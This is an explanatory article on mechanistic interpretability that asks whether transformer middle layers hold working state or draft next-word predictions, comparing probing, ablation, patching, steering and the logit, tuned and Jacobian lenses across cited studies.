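# Do the middle layers of a transformer hold working state or draft predictions?

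## What would it mean for a middle layer to hold working state?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. Nearly all current models, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and produce the prediction at the end. The prediction is easy to inspect because it is a list of words and their probabilities. The layers in between contain only long lists of numbers, and no engineer decided what those numbers would represent. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what they represent by examining them and by changing them to see what happens.

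Researchers disagree about what the middle layers hold. They may hold drafts of the next word that improve with each layer, or intermediate results, like the subtotal someone keeps in her head while adding but never says aloud. Some of the content may turn other computations on or off, carry information to another part of the text, or have no effect. The disagreement matters in practice because researchers now read words out of middle layers to audit models, and a word found there means something different under each account.

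### From tokens to a prediction

The first step is to cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token gets a vector, typically several thousand numbers long. That vector is the start of the *residual stream* at the token's position, and every layer adds something to it. If h(l) is the vector at one position after l layers, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + MLP

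The two added terms come from the two parts of a layer. Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads. A head compares the vector at the current position with those at earlier positions, weights each position by how well it matches, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. One set of learned matrices determines which positions the head reads from, and another determines what information it moves. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes MLPs as transforming content and retrieving facts. In the standard design, attention runs first, so the MLP's input includes what attention added.

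Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the vector after 30 layers is the original token vector plus the outputs of 30 attention blocks and 30 MLPs. What layer 10 wrote is still there at layer 30 unless a later layer has cancelled it. The stream is also a bottleneck, because layer 30 can access what layer 10 computed only through what layer 10 wrote to the stream, at this position or another.

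After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the *unembedding*, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. The model doesn't normally multiply the vector at layer 20 by the unembedding, so nothing forces that vector into a form that would give meaningful scores.

Training doesn't force it either. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable, and it changes the middle layers only according to how they affect the output. Two networks with identical outputs have the same loss, even if they work quite differently inside.

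The vector at a given position can also help predict words beyond the next one. Attention at later positions can draw on it, so training also rewards content that becomes useful twenty words later. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked him to write. At the words "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves the fact that he played basketball, even though "basketball" is an unlikely next word and no question about sport has come up yet.

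Nanda thinks argument alone gives some reason to expect working state. Frontier models can answer something like (3 + 4) * 2 without writing out any steps. The natural procedure first computes 7, which appears in neither the input nor the output. The residual stream is the only channel between layers, so 7 should be somewhere in it. This is a good argument, but it assumes that the model uses the natural procedure, and a network may have learned one that no person would use. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to extract a single digit of a number written in another base. The textbook formula for that task leaves little choice about the intermediate steps, yet the internal route they tested did not carry the intermediate values to the output. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a model has working state, and where.

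### Five accounts of one vector

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), the paper that Nanda reviewed, contains a useful test case. The prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the next word should be "8". This is called a *two-hop question* because the obvious way to answer it is to infer that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Suppose a readout finds "spider" in the middle layers, first at the position of "webs" and then at the position of "is". What role does it play there?

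"Spider" could be a *draft prediction*. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) summarizes the view that transformers form coarse guesses about the next token and refine them layer by layer. "Spider" would then be a poor early guess at the word after "is", on the right topic but the wrong kind of word, and later layers would replace it with "8".

The representation of the animal could instead be *working state*. In that case, earlier layers inferred the animal and wrote it into the residual stream, and later layers use it to look up the number of legs, even if the model never outputs the animal's name.

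A third possibility is *gating*. The "spider" signal might switch on a computation, such as retrieving a number of legs, without supplying the information that determines the number. That information would come from elsewhere, for instance directly from "spins webs".

In *routing*, a representation helps move information between positions. "Spider" at the position of "webs" might be information that an attention head will move to "is", where the model has to produce the answer. Or "spider" might be part of a signal at "is" that makes the head attend to "webs" and not to "number".

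Finally, "spider" could be a *by-product*. The word "webs" brings up spiders just as it brings up silk, and the association may remain in the stream while the model gets "8" by another path, such as a direct link between legs, webs and eight. A readout would still find "spider", but no later layer would use it to answer this question.

To tell these accounts apart, one can replace "spider" with "ant" partway through the computation. A common way to do so is a coordinate swap. Let v_s be the direction in the vector space that stands for spider, and v_t the direction that stands for ant. The experimenter works out how much of each the vector h contains, exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest alone:

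h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c), with V = [v_s v_t] and c = V⁺h

Here c is the pair of amounts, V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V (the matrix that recovers the amounts from h), and σ swaps the two amounts. If h contained 5 units of spider and 1 of ant, it contains 1 of spider and 5 of ant after the swap. The remaining layers then run as usual.

| Account | What "spider" is midway | Next word after the swap to "ant" | A further sign |
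|---|---|---|---|
| Draft prediction | An early guess at the next word | Still "8", perhaps with some extra probability on the word "ant" | An early swap matters less than a late one, because later layers rewrite the guess |
| Working state | The animal whose legs later layers look up | "6" | The same swap changes other answers about the animal to suit an ant |
| Gating | A signal that turns on a computation, with the value coming from elsewhere | Still "8" if "ant" turns on the same computation; another kind of answer if it does not | Removing "spider" does harm, while another animal in its place does not |
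| Routing | Cargo on its way from "webs" to "is", or an address that steers attention | For cargo, "6" if the swap at "webs" comes before the transfer and "8" if it comes after; for an address, a wrong or vague answer | Cutting the attention connection between the two positions blocks the effect |
| By-product | Nothing that this task needs | Still "8", with all probabilities nearly unchanged | Removing "spider" changes nothing either |

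An unchanged "8" is hard to interpret, because it fits a draft, a by-product and the simple kind of gating. It could also mean that the experimenter picked a bad direction for "spider" and swapped something irrelevant. A "6" is more informative but not conclusive, because gating can be fine-grained. Suppose the network has one switch for each animal, so that the "spider" switch opens a pathway that outputs 8 and the "ant" switch opens another that outputs 6. The swap then produces "6" even though no later layer retrieved anything about an ant. (Many current models have MLPs with an explicit multiplicative gate, so they have a mechanism for such switching.) To rule this out, one would have to repeat the swap with other questions, such as what the animal eats or how many wings it has, because a stored value can serve all of them but a switch that only selects a leg count can't.

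The same content can be cargo, in transit to another position, at one token and working state at another. If attention carries "spider" from "webs" to "is" and the layers above then look up how many legs a spider has, "spider" is cargo at "webs" and working state at "is". The residual stream is a sum of many contributions, and many researchers believe that models pack more meaningful directions into a vector than it has dimensions, a hypothesis known as superposition. The vector at "is" can therefore contain "spider" as an input to later layers, a growing "8" as a draft, and an address for attention, all at once.

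The mix can also vary with depth. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, Gurnee and colleagues found task-related concepts through the middle layers and mostly the next output word in the last few. The mix can vary with the task too, although the name of a passage's language was about as readable when the answer depended on it as when it did not. So a claim worth testing is narrower than "the middle layers hold working state" and specifies the content, range of layers, positions and task.

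### Four kinds of experiment

*Probing* tests whether content is present. The researcher records the vectors for many prompts and trains a simple model, usually a linear one, to predict a chosen quantity from them, such as which animal the prompt describes. Success shows that a simple readout can find the information, but not that any later layer uses it, or even that the network computed it. Darade and Thorat could decode some of their intermediates nearly as well from untrained networks as from trained ones.

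A probe's failure to find a value is also weak evidence that the value is absent. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, wrote sets of arithmetic questions that differed in only one digit, so any difference between the resulting vectors had to come from that digit. In Ouro-1.4B, a small model from 2025, a probe that compared the variants read the digit from the last prompt token with 92–97% accuracy. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, was only 15–23% accurate (guessing gives 10%), even though the digit was present. An irrelevant number and a colour word also left traces at that token, so a probe that seems to read a computed sum may be reading the numbers that went into it.

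*Ablation* removes something and measures what changes. To remove a direction w from a vector h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h_new = h − (h·w / w·w) w

If the model then fails at the task, the task depended in some way on what the experimenter removed. But the failure may come from the intervention itself, since the remaining layers now receive a vector unlike any that occurs naturally. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to a parallel in zebra finches. When researchers suddenly silence a certain song region of the brain, singing breaks down at once, yet the birds recover after a permanent lesion there. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions downstream. Ablation can also understate a component's role. Later components of a transformer partly make up for a missing attention head, so the head may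 have contributed even if removing it has little effect.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation instead of removing it. The researcher runs the model on a second input, records an activation, and inserts it at the same place in the first run. The later layers therefore receive a value that occurs in normal use, and if the answer moves towards the second input's answer, the activation carried information that affects the answer. Patching alone cannot show which part of the activation affected the answer. Replacing the whole vector at "is" late in the spider prompt with the vector from a prompt about ants will probably make the model give "6", but that vector may already contain the finished answer. One remedy is to choose the inputs carefully. Darade and Thorat used pairs that differed in the number alone, the base alone or the digit position alone, so that they could trace a change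 in the answer to one of the three. Another remedy is to patch only the directions in question, which is roughly what a coordinate swap does.

*Steering* adds a vector: h_new = h + αv, where α sets the strength. It is the easiest of these interventions to carry out. It shows that a direction can affect the output, but not whether the model uses that direction without the intervention. For example, adding a large "ant" vector may simply make the model more likely to output "ant". At high strength, the added vector may also just be breaking the model, which Nanda, discussing his own steering results, says is always hard to rule out.

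### What counts as proof

None of these experiments is enough on its own. For "spider" to count as working state in the leg question, the vector should contain that content, some later computation should read it, changing it should change the answer as the task's rule requires, and simpler explanations of the same results should fail.

Philosophers have proposed a similar requirement to the one that something reads the content. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria for representation, one of which is that a system must use the information in a pattern of activity to perform the task. Showing this takes more evidence than a changed answer. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, because an intervention can show that a component matters while leaving several explanations of what it does. They advise researchers to specify the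 supposed operation in advance and use it to predict where the effect should appear, which later quantities should change and which should not. In the spider case, some attention head or MLP in a later layer should respond differently after "ant" is swapped in, and blocking its access to that content should cancel the effect of the swap.

The condition about the task's rule is needed because a damaged network would also stop answering "8". Swapping in an ant must produce "6", and swapping in a bird must produce "2". Arithmetic provides a stricter test. In (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, the first intermediate result is 21 and the answer is 49. If an experimenter changes the 21 to 22, the answer must become 51, and no everyday association links 22 with 51. Harding also holds that a real representation must be capable of being wrong, a condition that *Representation in large language models* rejects. This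 disagreement matters little for these experiments, because a swap creates the error. The vector then contains an ant although the prompt describes a spider, and the experimenter can check whether the answer becomes "6".

The hardest part is ruling out simpler explanations. The direction for "spider" might overlap with the direction for "8", in which case swapping animals would also insert the new answer directly. One can test for this by swapping the answers themselves and comparing the layers at which each swap works. If later layers derive the number from the animal, the animal swap should start to work in earlier layers than the answer swap. Nanda considers a subtler alternative. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general "Frenchness" direction with a "capital city" direction and produce Paris without ever representing France specifically.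 The two hops would then run in parallel rather than in sequence. Comparing layers helps here too, because France and Paris would both depend on the same Frenchness direction, so swapping either should work about equally well.

Merin adds a check to distinguish computed values from copies and mixtures of the inputs, which suits arithmetic best. The check compares problems that are identical except that one says plus where the other says minus. A computed intermediate should be a + b in the first problem and a − b in the second, whereas a generic mixture of a and b would make both combinations readable in both problems. To test whether the model uses the candidate value, Merin takes the component that encodes it, removes the directions that encode the copied digits, and replaces what remains. Merin then compares the effect with that of replacing a random component of the same vector.

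Content can meet this standard even if the model has other ways to reach the answer. Transformers have plenty of redundancy, and Barez and colleagues report that the circuits researchers find, meaning the sets of connected components that seem to produce a behaviour, typically account for 60–80% of the variation in it. If a swap works on most prompts and fails on some, the model could still be holding working state and have a backup. A single successful swap is not enough to show working state, however. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", Sonnet 4.5's top answer went from "8" to "6", but that result alone would be explained equally well if the swap had carried in the answer "6" itself, or if the model had a separate switch for each animal.

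## Do middle layers already hold a draft of the next word?

The argument for the draft-prediction view is that every layer adds to the same vector and training rewards better predictions, so it would be natural for a transformer to form a rough guess early and improve it a little at each layer. The middle layers would then hold an unfinished version of the output.

The *logit lens* makes it possible to look. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post about OpenAI's GPT-2. Normally, the scores for the next token depend on the vector at layer l and on everything that later layers add to it:

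scores = W_U · Norm(h(l) + later additions)

Here W_U is the unembedding and Norm is the model's final normalisation. The logit lens sets the later additions to zero:

logit lens(h(l)) = W_U · Norm(h(l))

A softmax then gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, at any layer and position, without any extra training.

In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, these distributions moved gradually towards the final one. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", earlier layers gave "oreceptor" and later ones gave the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens showed "million" before the final prediction of a comma (the real text has "billion"). The early guesses were often wrong but sensible, and by the middle layers the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top.

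As nostalgebraist points out, a network could rotate the vector at every layer and still perform exactly the same computation, but the lens would then produce gibberish. GPT-2 instead mostly keeps one format from layer to layer. Two possible reasons, according to nostalgebraist, are that a layer that changes little is easy to learn and that the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over one big one. Nobody trained the lens to match the model's predictions, so its success is good evidence that at least some middle-layer content already has the form of a prediction.

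One of the post's examples fits less well. The text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later began the same phrase again. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The model must have kept "plasma" somewhere to copy it, and the lens could still pick up traces of the word at its first occurrence, many layers up. So for most of the stack, the information that determined the output was at another position, and the lens showed no draft of the word at the position that had to produce it. The post warns that the lens shows only some of what is happening inside the model.

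### A translator for each layer

The logit lens worked much worse on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically gave some words too much probability. Its word probabilities, averaged over many texts, differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, a small Pythia model and one about 75 times larger differ by 0.0068 bits.

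They offer two explanations. What the later layers add is not zero on average, so leaving it out shifts every result. The same content may also lie along different directions at different layers. The *tuned lens* corrects for both by giving each layer a translator, which consists of a learned matrix A_l and a learned vector b_l:

tuned lens(h(l)) = logit lens(A_l h(l) + b_l)

The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the translator, so as to minimise the average over many texts of

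KL(p_final ‖ p_lens) = Σ_v p_final(v) log [p_final(v) / p_lens(v)]

where v runs over the vocabulary. This quantity is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when the lens gives a low probability to tokens that the final layer considers likely. The target is the model's final distribution and not the word that actually came next in the text, so a translator gains nothing by learning things that the model doesn't know.

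On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens, and its predictions generally improved with each layer. Sometimes its predictions from earlier layers were better than the model's output. When Belrose and colleagues gave three small models a series of wrongly labelled examples and then a new case to label, the lens's accuracy peaked at an earlier layer and fell to chance by the last one. A usable answer, something like a draft, was present partway through, and the later layers apparently replaced it with one that followed the bad examples.

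### Guess, then refine

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account, "Guess-then-Refine", based on the tuned lens. They studied GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, all released between 2019 and 2024. They gave each model Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top-ranked next token at every layer.

At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus made up more than 75% of the top guesses, but they made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced around 80% of those frequent-token guesses and nearly all of the first-layer guesses that fell outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues interpret this to mean that early layers have gathered little context, so the model relies on how common each word is and revises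 the guess as it gathers more context.

How long the revision takes depends on the type of word. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" first reached the top of the list around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives got there closer to layer 20.

A model recalling a fact may need several tokens for the answer, as when it completes "The Statue of Liberty is located in" with "New York City". For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the correct first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens can be expected to appear at earlier layers, since "City" is easy to guess after "New York". But the first token also took longer to appear in longer answers, at about layer 25, compared with about layer 15 for one-token answers. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model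 may have to anticipate the rest of the answer before it can produce the first token. However, the two groups contain different facts, and the one-token answers may simply be easier to recall. When the models recalled a wrong answer, the first token of a longer answer no longer needed extra layers, although later tokens still tended to appear at earlier layers than the first.

One experiment in the paper doesn't rely on a lens. The researchers ran a model on a sentiment question, recorded the vector at the position where it would answer, and patched that vector into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they patched early layers, the model still answered A, B, C or D. When they patched layers after a transition point in the middle of the model, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. In three of the four models, the transition happened at roughly the layer where the tuned lens first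 ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama3-8B it did not, because the lens kept ranking "neutral" highly, which wasn't an option. The experiment shows that by the later layers, the vector holds enough information to determine what kind of answer the model gives. That information could be a draft that ranks "positive" and "negative" highest, or a signal for the task, which later layers use to select an answer.

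The evidence for the frequent-word guesses is weaker. If an early vector contained nothing that helped to predict the next word, the translator would minimise its loss by ignoring the vector and using b_l to reproduce the average frequency of each word. "The" and the comma would then rank highest, even though the model had guessed nothing. The plain logit lens doesn't show these guesses. Most of its top tokens in early layers come from outside the thousand most frequent, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its failure to decode those layers.

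They checked whether the tuned lens was creating the pattern. On average, it gave frequent words about the same probability as the final layer does, but its training pushes it towards that match anyway. They also retrained it with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" remained one of the most common top predictions in early layers, so the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of the loss. This doesn't show that the model itself predicts "the" and then changes its prediction, since no experiment altered the supposed early prediction to see whether later layers changed as a result.

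### Tokens that settle late

If the model refines a draft, a difficult token should need more refining than an easy one. Belrose and colleagues found some support for this in Pythia 12B. They counted the layers before the tuned lens's top answer stopped changing. As a measure of difficulty, they used how late in training the model settled on an answer to the same question. The two were positively correlated on all eleven tasks reported, with coefficients from 0.16 to 0.66.

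*Think Deep, Not Just Long* applies a related idea to reasoning models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. It uses the unembedding without a translator, and measures the distance between a middle-layer distribution p and the final distribution q by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H is entropy. A token settles at the first layer where D falls to 0.5 or below. Tokens that settle only in roughly the last 15% of layers count as "deep-thinking tokens"; in GPT-OSS-120B, with its 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later. The share of such tokens in a response is its deep-thinking ratio.

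The researchers sampled 25 responses to each question in three mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. They sorted the responses into five groups by ratio and compared the groups' accuracy. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between ratio and accuracy averaged 0.69 and was negative in only two combinations. The correlation between response length and accuracy averaged −0.59. The researchers also estimated each response's ratio from its first 50 tokens and took a majority vote among the half with the highest ratios. This matched or beat voting among all the responses and used about half the compute.

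The result depends on the choice of distance, though. For GPT-OSS-120B on one of the competitions, replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the KL divergence changed the correlation from 0.87 to −0.70. When the researchers raised the same model's reasoning setting, its accuracy rose but its ratio fell. They suggest that the model then does more of its work by writing a longer text and less within each token. The ratio therefore isn't a general measure of how much a model reasons.

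Even where the correlation holds, late settling doesn't favour the draft view. The token after "=" in a calculation, for example, tends to settle late. The model may hold a wrong number there and keep correcting it, or it may compute subtotals in its middle layers and write the answer into the vector only once it has finished. Both processes would produce the same curve, but in the second there would be no draft to revise in most of the layers.

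### What a next-word readout cannot tell apart

Both lenses turn any vector, even one of random numbers, into a prediction of the next word. The tuned lens is also trained to make its prediction as good as possible. A good prediction therefore shows that the vector contains information about the output, but not that this information functions as a prediction inside the model.

Steady improvement in predicting the next word from layer to layer doesn't show that the middle layers hold a draft of it. An image classifier might detect edges first, then curves, then eyes and finally faces. A readout trained to name the object in the picture would do better at each stage, but the output of an edge detector isn't a rough guess at "dog". Any network that builds its output from simpler features would show the same trend.

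A better test is whether one readout works at many layers, because a running prediction that the model keeps and updates should stay in roughly the same format. The evidence is mixed but moderately favourable. The logit lens is such a readout, and it works over much of GPT-2 but fails in several other models. In Pythia 12B, a translator trained for one layer usually worked at neighbouring layers with only a small loss, but less well at more distant ones. This fits a running prediction whose format drifts, but it also fits a residual stream that carries all kinds of content forward with little change, which the architecture makes easy.

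Belrose and colleagues tested whether the information that the tuned lens uses also affects the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions with the most influence on the lens. They then erased each direction from the model's own vectors, by setting it to its average value, and measured the change in the final output. The directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and none was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. The lens therefore does not rely mainly on by-products that the model doesn't use.

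But it doesn't distinguish a draft from working state. In the question about the animal that spins webs, suppose later layers use "spider" to look up the number of legs. A translator trained on the final output could learn to convert "spider" directly into a higher probability for "8". Erasing "spider" would then change both the lens's prediction and the model's, just as erasing a draft of "8" would.

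### Middle layers that do better at other tasks

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found in *Layer by Layer* that a middle-layer vector is often more useful than the final one. That would be odd if the middle-layer vector were only an unfinished version of the final one. They used the vectors from each layer as summaries of texts and tested them on 32 tasks, such as sorting texts into categories and grouping similar ones. The models included Pythia, Llama3, the non-transformer Mamba, and BERT, which learns by filling in blanks. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle.

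Skean and colleagues think the last layers become too specialised in the training task. To predict the next word, a model has to end with a vector that distinguishes "the" from "a", and the topic of the passage may no longer matter much by then. They found the same mid-depth peak in an image model called AIM, which learns by predicting the next patch of a picture. Four image models with other training objectives kept improving up to their final layers. The researchers conclude that predicting what comes next causes the peak. One such image model is weak evidence for that, and BERT, which doesn't predict the next word, still did better in its intermediate layers.

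They also argue that the middle layers compress the text, keeping what is essential and filtering out noise. To measure this, they take the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt and compute how evenly their variation spreads over different directions:

S = −Σ_i λ_i log λ_i

where λ_i is the share of the i-th direction (an eigenvalue of the matrix of the vectors' inner products, divided by the sum of all of them). In Pythia this entropy dips in the middle of the stack, and the dip deepens during training. However, a few very large components could produce a dip by themselves. Belrose and colleagues found two dimensions in Pythia 12B that dominate the variation from layer 4 onwards, so low entropy isn't necessarily a sign that the model has discarded noise.

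The task results are more convincing than this explanation of them. They show that middle layers contain information, in an easily usable form, that the final vector has lost or made harder to find. The view that middle layers hold only a draft of the next word can't explain that, but one could amend it to say the vector is a draft with a lot of context still attached. The experiments can't rule this out because the classifiers that benefited from the information were outside the model, so the results don't show that any later layer uses it.

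### English words on the way to Chinese

Translation is the most awkward case for the draft view. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. They gave it four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate into Chinese. They chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so they could read each version's probability directly. They used the logit lens because a tuned lens learns to match the final output, which is Chinese here, and would hide an intermediate step in another language.

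In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English word "flower" had noticeable probability in the first 40. The distribution over the vocabulary was nearly uniform there, at about 14 bits of entropy out of a possible 15. From layer 41 to 70, the entropy was only 1 to 2 bits and the English word dominated. The Chinese word became more probable than the English one in the last ten layers. The pattern also held in the two smaller models, and in a task where the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose along with that of its English equivalent.

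"Flower" is a bad forecast of the next token. The examples in the prompt show that a Chinese word comes next, but the lens assigned high probability to English for about thirty layers. The later layers then combine the concept with information about the target language and produce a different word. This makes "flower" close to the definition of working state, even if we call it a draft of the meaning that still lacks the right language.

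Wendler and colleagues don't think that the model literally translates into English first. They measured how closely a vector h lines up with the output tokens:

E(h)² = average of cos²(h, u_i) / average of cos²(u_i, u_j)

Each u_i is the row of the unembedding for one token, so E is about 100% for a typical output token. For the middle-layer vectors it was around 20%, and it rose to only 30% when Chinese words replaced English ones in the lens. Most of such a vector points in directions that have little effect on the scores, so the logit lens barely detects them. The paper proposes that the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language, and that English words such as "flower" appear in the lens because, after training on mostly English text, the concepts lie closer to them than to Chinese words.

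Llama-2 dates from 2023, but Gurnee and colleagues found a similar split in Claude Sonnet 4.5, with task concepts in the middle layers and output words in the final ones.

The draft view is therefore well supported for the upper layers, where even the plain logit lens, which isn't trained to match the output, converges on it. In the middle layers, the lenses find some information about the output, and experiments on Pythia show that the model depends on much of what the tuned lens reads. These results don't show whether later layers revise that information or compute with it. One could test this in Llama-2 by replacing the concept "flower" with "snow" around layer 50. The model should still produce the Chinese for "flower" if that concept is only an early guess at the next word, but it should produce the Chinese for "snow" if later layers translate whatever concept they receive.

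## How can one read content that the model is not about to say?

Next-word readouts such as the logit lens and the tuned lens can miss working state, because intermediate results are often words the model never outputs. In the leg question, a good next-word readout should show the answer "8", not the intermediate result "spider".

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed another readout, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens scores each word by how strongly a vector would push the model, on average over many unrelated texts, towards producing that word now or later.

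### From a small change to a lens

Take the vector h at layer l and position t of some text, and add a tiny vector δ to it. The remaining layers process the altered vector, and attention carries part of the change to later positions. The final-layer vector therefore shifts a little at position t and at every later position t′. If δ is small enough, each shift is proportional to it:

shift in h_final(t′) ≈ J(t, t′) δ, where J(t, t′) = ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

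J(t, t′) is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. The number in row i and column j is how much the i-th entry of the final vector changes per unit change in the j-th entry of the middle-layer vector. Ignoring normalisation, multiplying the shift in the final vector by the unembedding gives the approximate change in every token's score at position t′.

This matrix describes one pair of positions in one text. Gurnee and colleagues averaged such matrices over starting positions, over present and later target positions, and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from material similar to a model's training data:

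J_l = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

The result is one fixed matrix per layer. To read a vector, one multiplies it by J_l instead of running the remaining layers:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_l h))

The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that describes the vector. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the logit lens is the special case of this formula in which J_l is the identity matrix, and that the two lenses agree at the last layer. Computing J_l requires no training, but for every text it takes one backward pass through the model for each entry of the vector.

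A made-up example with two-entry vectors shows what the matrix J_l does. Suppose the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "the" and (0, 1) for "spider", and h is (1, 0.2). Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens ranks "the" first, with a score of 1 against 0.2 for "spider". Now suppose the remaining layers, on average, swap the two coordinates. Then J_l h is (0.2, 1), and the J-lens ranks "spider" first. The logit lens is wrong here because it treats h as a final-layer vector, whereas at this layer a large first coordinate leads the model to output "spider".

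The same calculation gives every token a direction in the middle layers. If u is a token's row of the unembedding, the token's score is u · (J_l h), which equals (J_lᵀ u) · h. The token's J-lens vector is v = J_lᵀ u. For "spider" in the example, v is (1, 0). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that v is also the direction in which a small step raises the token's average score fastest, because the average of many derivatives is the derivative of the average. Gurnee and colleagues used these vectors for their coordinate swaps.

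*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed words like "been", "not" and "a" in lower layers, then "spider" and "legs" after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. The J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked the spider first from layer 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it. This is a single prompt, but it shows the kind of difference to expect.

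### What averaging removes, and why later words count

On a single prompt, the derivative mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with its current use of the concept. In the leg question, slightly strengthening "spider" may well make "8" more likely because the model is looking up a number of legs, but it won't do so in a recipe or a news report.

Suppose that a step along some direction raises the later score of "spider" by 0.5 in each of 1,000 texts, and the score of "8" by 2 in only one of them. In that one text, "8" would come first, but the average increase across all the texts is 0.5 for "spider" and 0.002 for "8". The lens therefore labels the direction "spider", which is more useful to someone who wants to know what the vector contains rather than what the model will say on this prompt. The drawback of averaging is that J_l doesn't describe exactly what the later layers do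 on any particular prompt. An effect that is positive in half of all contexts and equally negative in the other half would average to zero.

The average doesn't need much data. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a lens based on only 10 texts found intermediate concepts better than the logit lens or the tuned lens did, and using 1,000 texts improved the results modestly.

Later positions matter because models often retrieve information before they need it, as with Michael Jordan and basketball. A derivative that counted only the effect on the current position would miss most of this early retrieval. Gurnee and colleagues built versions of the lens that use only the current position or only later ones, and they describe the results as fairly consistent across versions. But in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda concludes from the same appendix that the current-position version is only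 mildly better than the logit lens, and that most of the J-lens's advantage comes from later positions. He adds that the tests may understate what the current-position version can do in earlier layers, because they count a concept as found if it shows up at any layer.

A change to h can alter both which positions later attention heads read from and what they move. Gurnee and colleagues also computed the derivatives with the attention patterns held fixed, which removes the first effect. This version of the lens worked about as well, and removing its directions could affect the output even more. So most of what the lens finds is probably content that heads move and later layers process, rather than an address that steers attention. The lens may be a poor tool for finding such addresses.

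### Why a trained lens skips to the answer

The tuned lens also has a matrix for each layer, but this matrix is trained. Nanda compares the training to linear regression, which learns what the final layer usually contains when a middle layer contains a given thing. If "Mars" in a middle layer is often followed by "red" at the final layer, the best matrix turns "Mars" into "red". The matrix has then learned the result of a lookup that the model's later layers have yet to perform.

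A derivative measures what would change if the vector contained slightly more "Mars". If two features always occur together but later layers use only one of them, a regression can't distinguish them and may give both some weight, while the derivative for the unused one is zero. Nanda also argues that such a tiny change leaves the nonlinear parts of later layers in the same state, so it doesn't trigger the further associations that a strong "Mars" signal would.

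This explains only part of the difference, because a derivative can still pass through a lookup the model is already doing. In a prompt that asks for the colour of Mars, a slight increase in "Mars" could directly raise the score of "red". Averaging over unrelated texts suppresses that effect, because few texts ask for a planet's colour.

The pattern appears in Sonnet 4.5 on a two-hop prompt with the answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, with "Mars" ranked lower, if it appeared at all. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but word fragments below about 58% depth.

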